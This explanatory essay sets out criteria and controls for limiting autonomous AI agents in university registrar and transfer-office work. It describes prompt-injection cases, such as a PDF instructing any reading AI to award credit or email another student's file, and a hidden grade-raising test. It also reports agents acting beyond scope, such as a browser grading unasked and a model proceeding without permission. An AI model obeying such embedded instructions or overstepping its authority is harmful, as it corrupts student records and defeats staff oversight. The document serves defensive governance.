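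### Why an institution might ban autonomous action

Suppose a clerk in a transfer office connects an agent to her account and has it process applications. Her account lets her read student files, edit transfer credit and send official transcripts. The agent needs only a few of these powers, but by default it gets them all. Universities can give staff broad access partly because training and the risk of dismissal discourage misuse. The risk of dismissal doesn't deter an agent, and Vermont treats whatever the agent does as the clerk's own action.

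The agent also works much faster than she does. Stanford University's *Responsible Agentic AI* warns that bulk edits and mass emails increase the impact of mistakes. If the clerk misunderstands the rule on pass/fail courses, she might get a dozen files wrong before a colleague corrects her, but an agent could make the same mistake across the whole autumn intake while she is at lunch.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which means hidden instructions like the white text that could inflate a mark in Canvas. An applicant's PDF could contain instructions for any AI that reads it to award credit for every course, or to email another student's file to an outside address. A draft-only tool would produce a bad draft, which the clerk might catch, but an agent could award the credit or send the file. A transfer office can't protect itself by opening only trusted documents, because its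 job is to read documents from strangers.

An agent's mistake may also cause harm before anyone reviews it. Kansas lists changed grades among the mistakes an agent can make before its user intervenes. If the agent sends an employer the wrong student's transcript, the registrar can ask the employer to delete it, but someone may already have read it. If the transcript is for the right student but has a wrong grade, the corrected copy may arrive after the employer has hired someone else.

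In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reported that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission. These findings come from internal tests of an unreleased model, so they show that the problem is real but not how often a university's agent would have it.

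Evidence from universities is limited. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents*, a page for teachers, repeats a claim that the Comet browser logged in to Canvas and began grading without being asked, but it gives no details of the case. The page's advice not to open Canvas with an unapproved agentic browser is still reasonable, because an instructor's account can usually change every grade in the course.

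### What a ban costs

A broad ban also covers actions whose mistakes hardly matter. Suppose an agent corrects spelling in 3,000 postal addresses a year. If a person spends a minute approving each correction, the approvals take 50 hours. If the agent worked alone and got 1% wrong, staff would have 30 addresses to fix. At five minutes each, the fixes would take two and a half hours, one-twentieth of the time needed for approvals.

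Reversibility is a good argument for letting the agent correct addresses, provided nothing important is about to be sent to one of them. The argument is weaker when people call an action reversible only because the software can undo it. A clerk can lift a registration hold in a minute, but the student doesn't get back a place on a course that filled while the hold was active.

Waiting for approval can harm students. Suppose 300 students have holds for unpaid balances, and each emails a letter showing that a sponsor will pay. A clerk can check 60 letters a day. If the courses they need fill after two days, 180 students will still be waiting. An agent could read all the letters within an hour, so a rule against acting without approval would cause the delay.

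The university could avoid that delay without giving the agent full autonomy by letting it suspend a financial hold for a week while staff check the letter. If the letter is forged, staff can restore the hold and remove the student from the course. Another student may have missed out on that place in the meantime, but wrongly blocking 180 students is probably worse. The agent would be allowed to give students temporary relief but not to impose a new penalty.

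A third objection is that approval fatigue can lead reviewers to approve requests without checking them carefully. Sending them fewer routine requests helps. Vermont also advises staff who cannot maintain effective oversight to consider whether an agent is the right tool, and for some tasks the best choice may be not to use one.

Universities can get much of the time saving from AI agents without letting them act autonomously. The University of Arizona's *How the U of A is Pioneering Agentic AI* describes a pilot that began in 2025 in the university's online degree programmes. The agent, made by a company called Risely AI, can read data from the teaching platform and the student information system, but it can write only to the CRM, the database in which staff record their contacts with students. When a student's grade average falls or a hold appears, the agent flags the student to a success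 coach and drafts an email, which the coach reviews and sends.

Arizona reports a 32-fold increase in "outreach productivity" but doesn't explain how it measured this. It was still collecting data on whether more students stayed enrolled, so the increase doesn't yet show that the extra emails helped students. The pilot is still a good example of an agent that does a lot of work without being able to change transcripts. Arizona is now developing projects with its registrar, financial aid and bursar's offices, where staff will probably have more reason to want agents to have write access.

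### Criteria for a ban

Approval can prevent a mistake, whereas monitoring can only lead to a repair. Autonomous action is therefore easiest to defend when the repair would come before any serious harm:

time to notice + time to undo < time until serious harm

Suppose an agent wrongly places a registration hold on a student. She discovers it two days later when she tries to register, and the office takes another day to lift it. She loses little if her course stays open for ten days, but if it fills within an hour of registration opening, it will be full before the hold is lifted.

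Five facts about an action help a university apply this test. The first to establish is whether the agent has write access. If it cannot change records or send messages, its mistakes have no effect until a person acts on them.

An agent that can only read restricted data can still cause harm by showing a student's file to the wrong person. The University of Maine System requires an AI environment approved for such data. Using one makes it safer for an agent to read the data, but sending the data elsewhere is still unsafe because the university can't undo a disclosure.

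Consequence means how badly and how soon a mistake could affect a student. Reversibility means whether staff could restore the student's situation as well as the old database entry.

Universities easily overlook detectability, which is whether someone would notice a mistake. United States University's risk factors and Stanford's definition of high risk both include reversibility, but neither includes detectability. Small errors can compound over time, which McConahay calls "procedural drift". If an agent rounds every transferred credit value down, no single record may look wrong, but some students will be a credit short when they apply to graduate.

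A university should prohibit an AI agent from acting autonomously when all three of these conditions are met: the agent can change a record or disclose restricted data, a mistake could seriously harm a student, and staff cannot count on noticing and undoing the mistake in time. Scoring each condition and adding up the points would be misleading, because a perfect undo function, for example, would earn points even though it doesn't help if no one notices the mistake.

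The time limit should be set for the busiest week in which the agent will work. A hold that may be harmless in July is harmful on registration day, and staff are unlikely to remember to change the agent's permissions in between.

### A reminder, a hold and a grade change

The criteria give different answers for three actions that a registrar might want to automate.

| | Reminder email | Registration hold | Grade change |
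|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted data | None needed beyond the recipient list | Balance or other reason for the hold | Grade and course record |
| Write access | Sends a message but changes no academic record | Changes whether the student can register | Changes the transcript |
| Consequence | Usually minor | May cost her a place on a course | May affect aid, probation or graduation |
| Reversibility | Staff can send a correction | Easy to lift, but the place may be gone | Easy to restore, but transcripts may have gone out |
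| Detectability | Good for wrong messages, poor for missing ones | Often noticed only at registration | Poor, especially if the grade rises |
| Autonomous action | Allow, with limits | Bar the agent from placing holds | Bar |

Staff can approve the reminder's wording and the rule for choosing recipients in advance. The agent then sends "The aid deadline is 1 March" to each student's university address. The first batch should be small, such as 50 of 2,000 students, so that staff can correct a wrong date before the rest receive it. Staff should also compare the number of messages sent with the number of students on the recipient list, because a student who never got a reminder won't report it.

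This permission should not extend to messages that the agent composes from a student's record, which a person should approve. If the agent wrongly tells a student that she has met all her aid requirements, she may miss a deadline. If it sends a message about her $2,300 balance to someone else, it discloses her finances.

Even the simple reminder may conflict with existing guidance. Vermont and Stanford both call for human involvement in external communications, but Stanford's pages are inconsistent about whether students are external. Its AI Security Framework includes students in the audience for internal agents, while its guide to risk levels counts them among people outside Stanford who interact with external-facing agents. A Stanford registrar would have to ask which definition applies before setting up the reminder.

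Universities can continue to place automatic holds for unpaid balances, but a person should confirm any hold based on an agent's reading of a message. For example, an agent might read an email from the film department about an unreturned camera, confuse two students with the same name, and block the wrong student's registration. She may not discover the mistake until the course she wants is full.

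Lifting a hold can be different, as the sponsor letters show, but the university should let agents automatically suspend only financial holds. A hold for misconduct or a missing vaccination may protect other people, so an agent shouldn't lift one even for a day.

Grade changes are the clearest case for a ban on autonomous action because complaints reveal only some of the mistakes. Suppose an agent wrongly lowers 20 grades and raises another 20. If 15 of the students with lowered grades complain, the registrar learns of only 15 of the 40 mistakes. Students whose grades rose have little reason to report the error, although one of them might receive a scholarship that should have gone to someone else.

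The ban can still allow software to enter a grade that people have approved. If a signed grade-change form identifies the student, the course, the old grade and the new one, the software can post that exact change and reject any other. The action is not autonomous, because a person has approved that specific change. It may also be safer than having a clerk retype the grade.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

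Staff can still install a browser agent after a university publishes a ban. The *Agentic AI Guidelines* from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, warn that agents are probably already accessing the university's systems "with no reliable means of detection". Vermont publishes technical controls for only one agent, Claude Code, so its rules for other agents still depend largely on staff following them.

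The simplest control is to give the agent read-only credentials, so it cannot change grades even if it misunderstands its task or follows a hidden instruction. Arizona does this for its student system, and Stanford recommends read-only access unless the agent needs to change data.

An agent that needs write access should have its own account. Staff can then give it fewer permissions than a clerk has, distinguish its actions from the clerk's in the log, and disable it without locking the clerk out. Stanford requires separate identities for agents that serve a department or deal with outsiders. Every action must be traceable to the agent, the person accountable for it, and the versions of the model and prompt in use.

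Stanford makes an exception for agents that help one person and use that person's login. It describes the damage they can do as "bounded to the individual". This is reasonable for a student's writing assistant, but a registrar's clerk may be able to edit thousands of transcripts, and a personal agent working through the clerk's account could affect all of those students. An exception for personal agents should therefore exclude anyone who can write to student records.

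Wharton proposes barring users from giving an agent access to their logged-in university session, a stricter rule than the similar one at Kansas, which covers only critical systems. Agents would instead connect through a separate interface that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a way for a service to offer AI tools selected data and functions. For example, the interface could let an agent read one course for an hour, even if the instructor can edit ten. If the instructor lost access, the agent would too.

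Wharton also recommends that agents access student records only through a university-managed service that doesn't retain the data. Otherwise, a copy of a student's file could remain in a chat history after the university had deleted the original. But because the AI service may not keep the full exchange, a good log in the student system becomes more important.

### Approval gates outside the model

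Some agents request the user's approval only when their own language model determines that an action needs it. Wharton considers this insufficient oversight unless someone has explicitly accepted the risk for the data and systems involved. In a transfer office, for example, an agent that misclassifies a grade change as a routine correction may also skip the approval request. A hidden instruction could also direct the agent to change the grade without telling the clerk.

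The student information system should require human approval for grade changes, because an agent may not follow an instruction to "always ask before changing a grade". The agent submits a proposed change, and the system keeps it pending until an authorised person confirms it. The agent's account must not have permission to confirm changes. The reviewer should see the old and new grades, and the system should apply only the new grade shown, so the agent can't alter it after approval.

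Requiring people to sign in again is another way to restrict an agent from outside the model. At Wharton, Workday and some other sensitive systems require this even if the user has already logged in to the university's network. An agent that has taken over the user's browser then can't enter these systems unless the user signs in. But if the user signs in and leaves the agent running, it may be able to use the open session, so signing in again can't replace approval of the change itself.

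### Logs, shutdown tests and repeated review

Logs should make an action traceable from the request to the result. Wharton wants to compare records from the AI service, the connecting interface and the destination system. If an approved agent reads a gradebook in Canvas, for example, all three logs should contain the request. If the request appears in the interface and Canvas logs but not in the log of the university's AI service, someone has probably connected an unapproved agent.

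The comparison works much less well for a browser agent that imitates its user. Canvas may record a visit that looks identical to the instructor's own, and her normal visits don't appear in the other logs either. Wharton acknowledges that no detection method is foolproof. It can control software on its own computers, but most students reach Canvas from personal devices. It also points out that someone needs access to all the logs and time to respond to them, which universities may forget when they budget for an agent.

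A university also must be able to stop an agent quickly. Stanford defines a kill switch as a mechanism that immediately halts the agent and releases its permissions, and requires the switch to be tested before the agent goes live. A useful test would run the agent on a copy of the student system, stop it after 30 of 100 changes, and check that the remaining changes don't go through later from a queue and that the agent's credentials no longer work.

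An off switch can't prevent the changes an agent makes before someone presses it. If an agent makes two changes a second and staff notice a problem after ten minutes, it has already made 1,200. With a limit of 30 changes an hour, it would have made about five. Stanford recommends rate limits, small batches and rollback plans, and for student records the rate limit may prevent more harm than the switch. Turning off the agent doesn't undo its changes, so a rollback also requires a record of the old values.

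Agents can gain permissions after launch. Stanford requires quarterly access reviews for departmental and external-facing agents. The reviewer should remove any permission the agent no longer needs. But if someone adds unsuitable write access the day after a review, it could remain for three months.

Stanford requires an agent to be reclassified when it gains write permissions, new data or a new audience, when its model changes materially, or after an incident or near miss. The agent must then go back to the review stage before deployment. The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* makes the university's security office responsible for reviewing a vendor's system whenever the product changes, particularly when it has a new model version. Minnesota's rule could mean many more reviews, but Stanford relies on the deployer to recognise that a change is material.

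Both rules require someone to know that the tool has changed. The Association for Institutional Research (2026) reports that many agentic systems are still at an early stage, but that vendors are increasingly building AI into platforms institutions already use. The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce new capabilities in advance and keep them turned off until the university has reviewed them.

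Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) reports that 99.7% of 2,254 IT and security leaders said their organisation had a formal policy on what data AI may access. Only about 51% said their organisation checked access against the policy in real time, and 19% said it could detect in real time when an agent exceeded its intended scope.

Delinea, which ran the survey, sells identity security and benefits if customers believe the gap is large, so these numbers should be treated with caution. The respondents worked at organisations with at least 500 employees in eight countries, all using or piloting AI, and the article gives no separate results for universities. The survey also found that 87% had an incident in which AI accessed more sensitive information than its task required, but this figure includes incidents that organisations only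 suspected. Wharton's admission about its own systems is better evidence that universities have an enforcement problem, though it doesn't show how common the problem is.

A university can test its own controls directly. Stanford suggests acceptance tests such as "no external emails without approval". A registrar could use a copy of the student system and give the agent a transfer application with a hidden instruction to raise a grade. She could then tell the agent directly to raise one. The student system should reject both changes. If the agent declines but its account has permission to make the change, the registrar still needs to remove that permission, because the agent may behave differently another time.
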